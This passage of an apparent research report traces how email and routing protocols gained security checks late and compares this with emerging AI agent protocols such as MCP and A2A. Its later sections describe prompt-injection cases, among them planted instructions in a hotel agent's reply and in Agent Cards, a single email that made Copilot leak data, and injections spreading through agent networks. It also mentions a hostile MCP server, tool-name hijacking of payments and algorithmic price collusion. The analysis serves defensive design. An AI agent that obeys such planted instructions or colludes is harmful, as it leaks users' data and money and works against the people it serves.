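3. run over many kinds of network
4. let different organizations manage their own parts
5. be cost-effective
6. make it easy to attach a new computer
7. account for the resources that people used

Clark wrote that ranking the goals in a different order would have produced an entirely different network. The US Department of Defense's research agency sponsored the network, and a military network has to keep working after it loses equipment. In a war, commanders care more about using every available machine than about recording who used it. Clark expected a commercial network to reverse these two priorities.

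Clark used "accountability" to mean tracking how much each user consumed, not tracing wrongdoers. Security was not on the list. In a 2013 commentary, Clark found it "somewhat odd" that the word never came up, and noted that the passage on surviving failures did not cover failures caused on purpose. Around 2008, Clark drew up requirements for a future internet and put security first.

To help the network survive failures, the designers stored information about each connection in the computers at its two ends and kept the machines in between simple. The network therefore had to trust those computers and had few ways to control one that misbehaved. This was tolerable while a few research groups ran a limited number of systems. The protocols for email and routing were also designed to trust their users, and engineers have been adding checks to both ever since.

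### How a forged email got through

Jon Postel specified SMTP, the protocol for delivering email, in 1982. A mail server delivers a message by connecting to the recipient's server and giving a return address, called the envelope sender. It then names the recipients and sends the message, which has its own From line. The two addresses can differ, and most email programs show only the From line.

Klensin (2008), the editor of a later version of the SMTP specification, gives a sample session in which Smith writes to three people at another company. The receiving server rejects one of them, Green, because it has no mailbox by that name, but it accepts Smith's address without checking it. A server could look up its own mailboxes, but in 1982 it had nothing to check an outside sender's address against.

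A criminal could therefore connect to a customer's mail server and give a bank's address as both the envelope sender and the From line, so that the message appeared to come from the bank. Klensin acknowledged that even fairly casual users could do this, but considered efforts to restrict sender addresses "largely misguided" because they would also block legitimate uses, such as one person writing on another's behalf. Klensin preferred to protect messages with digital signatures, which the software at both ends would have to support.

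### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), first published in 2006, a bank uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, to list the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the connecting server is on the list. But *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPF checks only the envelope sender. A criminal can put their own domain on the envelope, pass the check and still show the bank's address in the From line.

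DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) followed in 2007. The sending server signs each message with a secret key, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key from DNS. A valid signature shows which domain signed the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. But criminals can sign with their own domains, and a missing signature proves little because many genuine senders don't use DKIM.

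The current DMARC specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), ties both checks to the From line. A message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain belonging to the same organization as the one in the From line. The domain's owner also publishes a policy requesting that receivers take no action on messages that fail ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine"), or refuse them ("reject"). According to EmailKarma's *Preparing your DMARC records for DMARCbis*, DMARC first appeared in 2015 as an informational document and joined the IETF's standards track in May 2026, 44 years after SMTP.

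The table below shows how four messages fare, assuming the bank uses all three protections with a "reject" policy:

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery with the bank's domain on the envelope and in the From line, unsigned | Fails | No signature to check | Fails |
| Forgery with the criminal's domain on the envelope and signature, and the bank's in the From line | Passes | Passes | Fails |
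| Forgery from a lookalike domain that the criminal has set up correctly | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Genuine message from the bank that a mailing list resends with a footer added | Passes for the list's domain | Bank's signature fails | Fails |

The lookalike domain passes because DMARC checks only whether a domain's owner authorized the use of its name. It doesn't check the display name, so a criminal can write the bank's name next to an unrelated address. With the mailing list, the opposite error occurs and legitimate mail fails the check, which is one reason receivers are allowed to ignore a domain's policy. PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489* reports that the new standard advises against strict rejection where mailing list traffic is common.

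### How widely domain owners use them

SPF is easy to publish, and *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a scan of 12.8 million domains, found it on 56.5% of them. DMARC adoption started slowly. Länge and colleagues cite measurements that put it at under 5% before 2019 and at about 50% of the million most popular domains in 2025.

Three surveys from 2026 distinguish domains that only publish a DMARC record from those that enforce it by requesting quarantine or rejection. They are the annual report of EasyDMARC (2026), which sells DMARC services; a daily scan by Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*; and a one-day scan by Chenard, in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*.

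| Survey | Most popular domains covered | Publish DMARC | Enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | 1.8 million | 52% | 23% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 1 million | 46% | 22% |
| Chenard, August 2026 | 99,300 | 58% | 37% |

The last column gives the share of all domains in each survey. Chenard's figures are higher partly because the most popular domains belong to larger organizations. Chenard runs a DMARC company, but anyone can repeat these counts because the records are public.

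Popular websites may not represent ordinary businesses. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) found that 60% of 129 organizations had no enforced DMARC policy in March 2026. For that 60%, DMARC would not stop a criminal from sending a shipping customer an invoice that appears to come from the organization's exact address.

### What the 2024 rules changed

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to their users would have to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The requirements began to take effect in February 2024, and Microsoft adopted similar ones in May 2025. A DMARC policy of "none" was enough to comply.

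Google's earlier, milder rule required some form of authentication and cut the unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. After the 2024 rules the number fell by a further 65%, or 265 billion messages in the year, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If both numbers describe the same mail, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. Fraud did not necessarily fall by the same proportion, since criminals can authenticate mail from domains they own.

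The number of popular domains with a DMARC record rose 79%, from 523,921 in 2023 to 937,931 in early 2026, according to Eagle Country's *New report DMARC adoption surges but most domains still don't enforce protection*. The rules can't explain all of that rise, because adoption was already growing, but Berezin sees a jump when they were introduced.

Many domain owners did the minimum. Berezin found that about a fifth of published records contain only the version number and a policy of "none", without even a request for reports of forgeries. Berezin concludes that the rules didn't get domain owners to enforce DMARC, because the share of publishers that enforce it has stopped rising. That is probably too strong, since if the number of publishers grows while that share holds steady, more domains are enforcing DMARC. Since November 2025, Gmail has increasingly rejected mail that doesn't meet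 the requirements, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, but those requirements still allow a policy of "none".

### Routing: networks that believed their neighbors

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach to neighboring networks, which pass this on. When two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block. BGP itself had no way to check whether a network had any right to the addresses it announced.

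On February 24, 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan on government orders. It announced a route to a block of 256 of YouTube's addresses so that Pakistani traffic to them would be dropped. Its international provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. YouTube was announcing a larger block of 1,024 addresses that included those 256, so routers elsewhere followed the more specific Pakistani route, and much of the world lost access to YouTube. About 80 minutes later, YouTube began announcing the 256 addresses itself, and then two blocks of 128, to win the traffic back. PCCW withdrew the false route 2 hours and 14 minutes after it first appeared, according to a timeline by RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East.

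The main protection is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which the regional registries began offering in 2011. The holder of an address block signs a statement naming the network that may announce it. Other networks can then discard announcements that conflict with a signed statement. If YouTube had signed its block and PCCW had checked, the false route would not have left Pakistan through PCCW.

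Few networks used RPKI in its early years. Signed statements covered less than a fifth of routes in 2019, when AT&T began discarding conflicting announcements from other large networks. Most of the biggest carriers followed AT&T over the next few years. In May 2024, signed statements passed half of routes in IPv4, the older and more common address format, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's monitor. That was 13 years after the registries started and 16 years after the YouTube hijack.

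RPKI checks only the network listed as a route's origin, so an attacker can list the rightful network there and pretend to be a stop on the way to it. BGPsec, a stronger protocol available since 2017, has each network sign its step of the path. It works only if every network along the path takes part, and almost none do.

RPKI also gave attackers a new target. In January 2024 someone used a stolen password to log in to the RIPE NCC account of Orange's Spanish network and published signed statements that named the wrong origin. Networks that checked RPKI discarded Orange's genuine routes, and many of its customers lost service for a few hours.

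### Why it takes so long to add protection later

Whoever adopts a retrofit usually does the work and takes the risk, while much of the benefit goes to others. A bank that enforces DMARC has to find every service that sends mail in its name, including forgotten ones, and may lose genuine messages if it misses one. Most of the people it protects are customers who would otherwise receive forgeries.

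The benefit also depends on how many others take part. Let L be a company's yearly loss from forgeries of its domain, C the yearly cost of preventing them, and f the share of its customers whose mail servers check. Enforcing DMARC pays for itself when

f × L > C

Suppose L is $10,000 and C is $3,000. The company should enforce DMARC only if more than 30% of its customers' servers check. Checking is of little use to the servers' owners until many domains publish policies, so each side has a reason to wait for the other.

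The formula also suggests that companies with the most to lose should move first. The report that Eagle Country reproduced found that 95% of Fortune 500 companies have DMARC records and more than 80% enforce them. By contrast, Sean Kamath, who commented on Berezin's article, runs two small mail servers for family. Kamath's mail already has trouble getting into Gmail and Hotmail. Kamath fears that a stricter policy would make this worse and has no time to process DMARC reports.

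A network that checks RPKI gains even less directly. Checking mostly protects other networks' addresses, and if one of those networks publishes a mistaken statement, the checking network's customers lose access to that network's sites.

Old systems also have to keep working during the change. "You can't rip out SMTP in one go," Dempster wrote on a security mailing list (*Sender Spoofing via SMTP*, 2005), so engineers had to work around it. A server that refused all unsigned mail would lose genuine messages from senders who hadn't upgraded. The new checks therefore had to be optional, which lets a forger pose as one of those senders. Adoption of optional checks can stay incomplete for a long time, as it has with DMARC.

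An organization with authority over the adopters can speed up adoption. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC and move to the "reject" policy within a year. Adoption rose from about 14% to more than 91% in eighteen months, and later to over 99%, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). The government had no such authority over foreign ports when Congress demanded that they scan every container.

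Google and Yahoo had leverage despite lacking formal authority, because few businesses can do without access to Gmail users. The IETF has no comparable way to enforce its standards. Browser makers used similar leverage to make the companies that issue website certificates log those certificates publicly.

Relying on large providers makes everyone else more dependent on them. Google decides what counts as acceptable mail, when the threshold applies and when rejections start, and it can change any of these without a vote. The extra checks also push small organizations toward Google and Microsoft, which already receive mail for 38.6% of the popular domains that accept mail. As the two companies handle more mail, their future rules will be more effective.

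### Would stricter protocols have lost?

Defenders of SMTP usually argue that leaving out the checks helped it spread. Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP* calls the choice of reliability over security reasonable, because in 1982 the internet was small enough for its participants to recognize one another. It also claims that this choice contributed to SMTP's wide adoption, but gives no data. Clark makes the related argument that the less the core design specifies, the more freedom later engineers have to build on it.

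Signed email offers some evidence of whether people would have accepted checks on who sent a message. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and S/MIME, the signature systems that Klensin recommended, have been available since the 1990s. Both require users or their employers to manage keys, and few people outside companies and governments have ever used them. Most people did not accept the extra work when it was optional, but they might still have used email if everyone had needed a key from the start. The internet's protocols also beat the more elaborate OSI protocols that many governments backed, but the two differed in too many ways for us to attribute that success to the lack of checks.

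Clark's paper also contains evidence against the defense. Attaching a computer to the internet took perhaps somewhat more work than with rival designs, because each computer had to handle tasks that the network handled in those designs. Programmers found this daunting at first but did it anyway. So early users were willing to do some extra work, at least when it got them a connection. A sender check would have given them almost no benefit in 1982, because they knew each other.

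Leaving out a sender check was easier to defend in 1982 than in 2001. SPF, DKIM and DMARC all publish their records in DNS, which was first specified in 1983, a year after SMTP, so Postel could not have included them. But DNS was in general use by 2001, when Klensin edited a major revision of SMTP, and spam was already a common nuisance. Neither that revision nor the one in 2008 required a sender check. By 2001 a check was also much harder to add, because millions of mail servers were running and a mandatory check would have cut off those that didn't upgrade.

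A designer can also leave room for a feature without requiring anyone to use it yet. In the mid-1970s the internet's designers considered variable-length addresses but rejected them because they would have been hard for the routers of the time to read quickly. Clark now thinks they would have served the internet much better in the long run. The internet ran short of addresses because their length was fixed, and networks have been moving to a longer format since the 1990s.

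*AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang et al., 2025) treats the internet's design as a time-tested model for agent protocols, with security as one of its five key elements. The history of email and routing suggests that security is the model's weakest part. The paper lists "externalized security" as a weakness of MCP, meaning that MCP leaves protection to the systems around it, as SMTP did. If A2A's maintainers made a new check mandatory now, the change would affect the few hundred providers known to publish Agent Cards and an unknown number of private users, whereas SPF had to reach millions of domains. MCP is much more widely used than A2A, so a mandatory change there would probably break far more software.

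## Where does the comparison with containers fail, and is it too early to fix a standard?

The comparison with containers fails mainly because a message can change what the receiving agent does, whereas cargo doesn't affect the crane that lifts it. Whether it is too early to fix a standard depends on which part is being standardized. Engineers have decades of experience with proving who sent a message, but little with sharing the state of a long task among agents from several companies.

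### A message can change what the receiver does

A crane operator can move a container without opening it, but an agent has to read a message to act on it, and the text can contain instructions as well as information. Suppose a travel-booking agent asks a hotel's agent for room rates, and the reply includes a line telling it to forward the customer's passport number. The booking agent's AI model reads the rates and the planted instruction as one stream of text, so it may follow the instruction.

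Cargo can do harm, as fires from mislabeled batteries show, but an agent that follows a planted instruction can also pass it on to other agents under its own name. Email is a closer precedent, because in May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm mailed itself to the contacts of people who opened its attachment.

This difference strengthens the security lesson from containers. A genuine number and an intact seal never proved what was in a box, and a verified sender proves even less about what a message will make an agent do. The difference also weakens a lesson people might draw from the container's success, that a standard can safely ignore contents. ISO could ignore them because they didn't affect how a crane handled the box.

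Messages to agents are easier to inspect than containers. Customs officers open few containers because each inspection takes time and labor, while software can read every message an agent receives with little of either. But a harmful instruction can look like an ordinary request, and agents reply within seconds, which leaves far less time for checks than the 24 hours customs officials have to study a cargo description.

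### Software is easier to replace than steel

Containers stay in service for a decade or more, and ships last longer, but an agent's operator can update it overnight. In the July 2026 version of MCP, 20 months after the protocol's launch, its maintainers removed protocol-level sessions, which had let a server keep track of a client between requests.

The container's history suggests that designers must get the basic dimensions right at the start, but that lesson is weaker for agent standards because software is easier to change than physical equipment. This difference does much less to weaken the lesson from email and routing that retrofits are slow. Both are software, yet adding sender checks took decades because each operator had reason to wait for the others. AI programs that write code may make each upgrade easier, but an operator who upgrades early can still lose contact with partners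 who haven't.

### A request has no dimensions

An inspector can check a container's length with a tape measure, but there is no such check for "a quiet hotel near the office." A conformance test, which is a public test of whether a product follows a standard, can check that an A2A message has a valid role and that a task moves only between permitted states. It can't check that two agents mean the same thing by "quiet" or that a task marked COMPLETED is really finished, so two agents can both pass and still misunderstand each other.

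Under a common protocol, twenty adapters can replace 190 custom connections between twenty companies, but the companies still have to agree on what their requests mean. This weakens the economic case for the protocol and strengthens the case for standardizing only what an outsider can check, as ISO did with the container. Researchers in the 1990s instead tried to standardize meaning.

### KQML and FIPA ACL

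The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) was developed in a US military research program in the early 1990s. Each message opened with a performative, a word for what the sender was doing, such as asking, telling or subscribing. Other fields named the sender, the receiver, the language of the content and an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary for a subject. An agent asking for a fare would name an airline ontology that defined "fare".

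KQML's designers never settled on a fixed list of performatives or defined them exactly. Developers added their own, so two programs that both used KQML often couldn't understand each other. The language also had no performative for promising to do something, which was a serious gap for agents that delegate work.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, wanted stricter definitions. Its Agent Communication Language (ACL) had 22 performatives, each defined in formal logic. For agent i to inform agent j that a statement p is true, the definition was:

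Precondition: Bᵢp ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼp ∨ Uifⱼp)

Intended effect: Bⱼp

Bᵢp means that i believes p. Bifⱼp means that j believes p or its opposite, and Uifⱼp means that j leans toward one of them. So the sender must believe the statement, not think the receiver already has a view on it, and intend the receiver to believe it. An agent that lies breaks this rule, but outsiders cannot inspect its beliefs, so no test could show whether a product complied. The computer scientist Munindar Singh raised this objection in 1998 and proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create.

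FIPA also specified directories and standard sequences of messages. In one sequence, an agent makes a request, and a second agent either refuses or agrees and later reports failure or a result. A2A's REJECTED, FAILED and COMPLETED states represent much the same outcomes. But A2A has no ontologies or logic of belief, and leaves the content of a request to plain language.

Researchers used FIPA ACL, often through a free Java toolkit called JADE, but it never spread across the open web. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mainly to the agents, which lacked the general reasoning needed for useful applications, so companies had little reason to adopt complex standards. The paper also found that the difficulty of agreeing on ontologies, or formal definitions of terms, held back the Semantic Web, a related effort to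 label web data for machines. Today's AI models can usually work out what a term like "fare" means from context.

If Petrova and colleagues are right, FIPA's failure is weak evidence that agent standards are premature now, because agents have since gained the ability they lacked. MCP's growth supports this view. But there is little proven A2A traffic between companies, so the explanation may instead be that few companies wanted their agents to deal with strangers in 2000 and few want it today. A narrative survey can't show which explanation is correct.

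### Why TCP/IP beat OSI

In the late 1970s ISO, the body that had standardized the container, began work on a complete family of network protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). It published the overall seven-layer design in 1984. From August 1990 US federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new networks.

By then the internet's protocols, TCP/IP, had been running for years. The managers of the ARPANET, the US military's research network, made its computers switch to TCP/IP in January 1983. That year the University of California, Berkeley, included working TCP/IP code in its version of the Unix operating system. A university could try TCP/IP immediately, while OSI products arrived late and were expensive. ISO also charged for its specifications, whereas the internet's were free.

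Committee compromises made OSI harder to use. Telephone companies wanted the network to set up a connection before sending data, while many computer makers wanted it to route each packet separately. ISO kept both options and defined five classes of transport protocol, so two products could both follow OSI and still fail to connect. In 1992 Clark described the IETF's alternative as "rough consensus and running code." The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

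Besides working code, TCP/IP had the advantage of years of military funding and, on the ARPANET, a mandate from managers who could cut computers off from the network.

Websites now prove their identity with X.509, a certificate format written for OSI's directory system and published in 1988. An A2A client that logs in by mutual TLS uses it too. OSI's failure is therefore better evidence against writing a whole family of protocols before people have used the parts than against early work on identity.

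### What successful protocols had in common

Dave Thaler and Bernard Aboba looked for more general patterns in RFC 5218, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (2008), written for the Internet Architecture Board. They compared cases such as HTTP, which carries web pages, and its forgotten rival Gopher. Early success depended most on whether a protocol met a real need and whether people could deploy it gradually, with benefits for the first adopters. When rivals were similar in these respects, open code and open specifications made a difference.

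Good technical design and security mattered little at first. Attackers often ignore a protocol until it has enough users to be worth attacking. Design, security and room for extension became important later, when a protocol outgrew its original purpose.

MCP does well on the early factors. A company can connect its own agent to its own database and benefit the same day. A2A offers a similar benefit inside one company, as it did at Eon, but two companies can't use it together until both adopt it. Thaler and Aboba chose their cases, so their findings are patterns, not probabilities. Still, the findings undermine one argument for waiting, that the market will pick the best protocol, because it may pick an insecure one that is useful and easy to adopt.

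### The IETF vote of July 2026

The IETF tests interest in a new subject at a session called a BoF ("birds of a feather") and may then charter a working group to write the standard. In March 2026, IETF participants presented at least six overlapping ideas for agents at a coordination session, according to the IETF's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)*.

In January, Raggett, of the web standards body W3C, described an early draft charter with three parts: a framework document, a protocol for long-lived sessions, and a protocol for collaboration between agents that would probably build on A2A. By the July meeting in Vienna, the scope in IETF slides had narrowed to the session protocol and the framework.

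*Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), the formal request for the meeting, described sessions in which agents and tools exchange chat messages, tool results and the model's context. Supporters gave the example of a customer who books a business trip and then says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight." The cancellation has to reach the right agent, possibly through several companies, while other parts of the task continue.

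On July 23 the chairs asked eight questions by show of hands. The results below come from a draft of the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). The votes were not binding, because the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
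| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

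At least 116 of the 154 people who voted to form the group with this charter did not vote that its scope was correct. They seem to have wanted to form a group first and agree on its subject later. The 124 votes against the scope were not all for narrowing it. Some speakers wanted to add revocation or signals for auditors, while others wanted to drop the framework.

Apart from the question about scope, the question about implementing the protocols got the fewest "yes" answers. IETF records list 368 attendees, so about one in nine offered to implement them. Given what happened with OSI, that is a warning sign, although many people who attend such meetings don't write software.

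### Wait for a proof of concept?

Stephen Farrell, a former IETF security area director, thought the group might do best to wait, because agents would have to pass along complicated information about who had authorized what, and nobody had shown that they could handle it safely. He suggested letting others produce a proof of concept and then deciding which gaps to fill. Another participant, Grace Rachmany, thought what supporters called fragmentation could be ordinary early experimentation.

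Brian Trammell saw agents as just programs talking to each other, and thought what's new is how quickly their connections change. He wanted to proceed with only the smallest set of basic functions needed to support that. Ted Hardie proposed concentrating on how context moves between parties that don't fully trust each other.

Both sides used MCP's recent redesign as evidence. Maxwell Gerber asked how a new session layer would work with a protocol that was about to remove sessions. Jonathan Rosenberg, who helped propose the group, replied in effect that MCP's difficulties with sessions showed the need for a separate protocol. Both could be right, because MCP's maintainers may have dropped a function that some users need. Even so, a standard written a year earlier around MCP's old sessions would already be out of date.

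Those who argued for starting early shared some of Farrell's worries. In *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, Rosenberg and Jennings (2025) argued that agent protocols might become the next layer of the internet and so needed careful attention to security, privacy and extension. They also wanted designs that limit the harm from AI models' errors. At the July meeting, Jennings said some uses might not be possible with reasonable security today, and gave the IETF's rigor as a reason to do the work there. Rosenberg and Jennings work for Five9 and Cisco, which sell communications products and could benefit from a standard.

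### What the IETF did next

The IETF moved faster on the narrower subject of how a client finds an agent. Participants discussed it two days before the agent protocol vote, and by October 22 the IETF had approved a working group, described in its *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), or DAWN. The group will specify a minimum set of public facts about an agent, such as how to reach it and which protocol it uses. Its charter excludes identity management, methods for judging trust and searches across the whole internet, but allows them to be added under a later charter.

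Eric Rescorla, who edited the current version of TLS, had objected to this approach in July. According to IETF notes, he complained that the group would solve the easy problem and had "no plan to solve anything difficult." An agent's address is useful without proof of the agent's identity, much as email was useful without proof of the sender's, and people may adopt discovery widely before anyone agrees on how to prove identity.

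The status of the agent protocol group is less clear. After the July vote, the area director promised a new mailing list and invited changes to the charter. DAWN's charter names AGENTPROTO among the groups it will coordinate with, but that doesn't prove that the IETF has chartered it.

At the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, a separate BoF took up auditing. The agenda listed AGENTPROTO as related work and set aside 30 minutes to discuss scope and charter, so the IETF was still deciding what an auditing group should do four months after speakers in Vienna had asked for audit signals.

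### Weighing early against late

A rough formula shows why the answer differs from one feature to another. Let p be the chance that a design fixed today turns out wrong, and D the cost of replacing it once people rely on it. Let R be the cost of adding the feature later, and H the harm that occurs in the meantime. Fixing the design now is cheaper if

p × D < R + H

Suppose replacing a wrong design costs twice as much as adding a missing one, so D = 2R. Even if waiting causes no harm (H = 0), fixing the design now is cheaper as long as the chance of error is below 50%. Harm during the wait raises that limit. The formula leaves out adopters whom a mandatory feature would drive away, and counting them favors waiting when the feature is a burden.

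For proving which company runs an agent, p is fairly low because websites have used certificates since the 1990s. For sessions, p is high, as MCP's reversal suggests. Rules for passing authority from one agent to another are the hard case. Farrell is right that they lack a proof of concept, but H could also be large. A mistake there could let an agent spend money or release data without permission.

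These are judgments, not measurements. They favor settling proof of identity early and holding back on sessions until developers have tried several designs.

### A small core with room to grow

Designers can also fix a few essentials and leave room to add the rest later. ISO set the container's corner fittings and first sizes, and later added taller boxes that cranes could lift by the same fittings. By contrast, engineers have spent decades replacing the internet's fixed-length addresses.

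Some agent protocols already work this way. An A2A Agent Card can list extensions and mark any of them as required. MCP's Tasks feature, which handles long-running work, is currently an extension. Under an August 2026 charter, Model Context Protocol plans to move Tasks into the core after feedback from people who have built it. The charter also requires the group to test proposed agent features with prototypes first, and the group may conclude that MCP's existing functions are enough.

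Extensions are a weak way to provide safety because they are optional unless somebody makes them mandatory. DMARC was optional too, and most popular domains still don't enforce it. A protection therefore belongs in the core if engineers have proved it elsewhere and it does little good until nearly everyone uses it. Proof of who runs an agent meets both conditions. The format for sharing context hasn't been proved elsewhere, and two companies can benefit from a format that only they use.

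A protocol could reserve a place in each message for delegated authority and leave the detailed rules until later. Justin Richer suggested something similar in Vienna, where he described the framework as a set of slots for the identity and authorization groups to fill.

Empty slots can stop working, though. TLS had always allowed new version numbers, but when engineers tested TLS 1.3, some network equipment dropped connections that used a new one. The designers had to make the new version look like TLS 1.2 and put the real number in an extension. Google's Chrome browser now sends meaningless values in some TLS fields so that products that can't handle unfamiliar values fail early. Agent developers could likewise send test values through a reserved field for delegated authority from the first version.

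## Which dangers can a communication standard for agents reduce?

A communication standard can help most against attacks on the channel, in which someone impersonates an agent or alters its messages. It can help less against attacks through message content, in which an agent treats text from another agent or a tool as an instruction. It has little influence on harm from many agents interacting, which can occur even when every message is genuine and looks harmless.

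### Attacks on the channel

Agent protocols can reuse the web's defenses against these attacks. A2A runs over encrypted web connections, which keep outsiders from reading or altering messages. Version 1.0 also requires an agent to check the caller's permissions on every operation, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a guide from an open-source project for connecting agents. A client that asks for a list of tasks gets only the ones it is allowed to see. Ghumare adds that an agent should give the same answer for a task that doesn't exist and for one that belongs to somebody else. Otherwise a stranger could guess task identifiers and learn which ones are real.

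An attacker can still copy a trusted company's Agent Card, change only the address and wait for clients to send tasks there. A signature on the card would reveal the change, but A2A makes signing optional.

In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an MCP server called postmark-mcp was secretly copying its users' emails to its author. Postmark, the email service whose name it used, had nothing to do with it. Earlier versions had worked normally. Encryption could not have helped, because users had chosen the server that received their emails.

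Another case involved Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. In early 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access its database. The database contained about 1.5 million keys that agents used to log in, so an intruder could have posted as almost any agent. A protocol can reduce this danger by having each agent sign its messages with a secret key that never leaves its owner, so that a leak from the platform would not expose the keys needed to forge signatures.

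### A threat model of four protocols

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agents that use Agora agree on their own message formats by exchanging documents. ANP gives each agent an identifier that it can prove is its own with a cryptographic key, without a central registry.

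The researchers, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, followed a risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They considered malicious people, hijacked agents and accidents as sources of threats, and looked for twelve weaknesses:

| Stage | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Setting up an agent or tool | Weak identity checks; registration files that anyone can alter; names that two agents or tools can share; no basic security policy |
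| Operation | No proof of which provider a tool belongs to; too little control over shared data; access that is too broad or lasts too long; no limits on the volume of requests |
| Updates | Old credentials that keep working; a possible return to an unsafe older version; unverified updates; changes in the outside software that an agent depends on |

For each weakness in each protocol, they rated the likelihood of an attack (L) and its impact (I) from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two:

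R = L × I

A risk score (R) of 1 or 2 counts as low, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. A weakness with medium likelihood (2) and high impact (3) scores 2 × 3 = 6, which is high.

None of the four protocols was low-risk on every weakness. MCP and Agora did worst. In MCP, a tool can register without strict identity checks, access tokens rarely expire, and nothing forces a server to revoke them after an update. A2A ranked in the middle because its login system limits how far an attacker can get with a stolen token. ANP had the strongest proof of identity, but the researchers still found ways around it through the software that agents depend on.

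These ratings come from reading specifications, because there were few public deployments to study. A high rating therefore means that a protocol doesn't require a protection, not that attacks are common. The paper's description of Agent Cards as unsigned was already out of date, because A2A had added a signature field in July 2025. Signing is optional, though, so a client still can't count on finding a signature.

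The researchers also tested one weakness in MCP. A program had to authorize a payment through a bank-approved provider, and it was connected to two servers that offered a tool with the same name. One server was genuine and the other hostile. They ran each setup 100 times:

| How the program chose a tool | Payments sent to the hostile server |
|---|---|
| First one listed, genuine server first | 0 |
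| First one listed, hostile server first | 100 |
| Best match to the task, genuine server's description fits better | 0 |
| Best match to the task, hostile server's description fits better | 100 |
| Random choice between identical descriptions | 52 |

The test shows that an attacker who controls a tool's description, or its place in a list, can decide where the money goes. It doesn't measure how often real products send a payment to the wrong place, because the results follow almost directly from the selection rules, and the last result is what a coin toss would give. Nothing in MCP ties a tool's name to its provider, so the client has to make that connection itself, for example by letting the user restrict payments to one server.

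### Attacks through the content

A hotel agent that hides an instruction in its list of room rates could pass every check on the communication channel, because it is the agent it claims to be and nobody has altered its message.

An attack can begin before the first task. Ghumare warns that the descriptions and example requests in an Agent Card end up in the client's AI model, so an attacker can plant instructions in the card. A signature does not prevent this if the attacker wrote the card.

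In June 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak a company's internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Authenticating the sender would not have helped, because anyone can send such an email from their own address.

Planted instructions can also spread from agent to agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which one doctored image could spread hostile instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would reach a million. Another study cited in the paper found that plain text could spread similarly,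 with each compromised agent forwarding the instructions to the next.

### Harm from many agents interacting

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may cooperate instead (collusion). Making each agent faithful to its owner doesn't prevent conflict, because the owners may want different things.

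Small errors can accumulate as agents pass information along. In one experiment, the AI model GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles eight times in a row, in styles such as one for teenagers, and was then tested on how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%, a loss of only about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. Newer models probably lose less, and the changes of style may have encouraged the model to drop details, but even small losses add up along a chain. A2A messages can carry files and links, so an agent could pass on the original request along with its own version, though the protocol doesn't require this.

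Collusion is harder to address because it may involve no messages, which leaves a communication standard nothing to act on. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations that began using pricing algorithms around 2017. Profit margins rose by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% in markets with only two stations when both used algorithms. The algorithms seem to have learned that undercutting each other was unprofitable.

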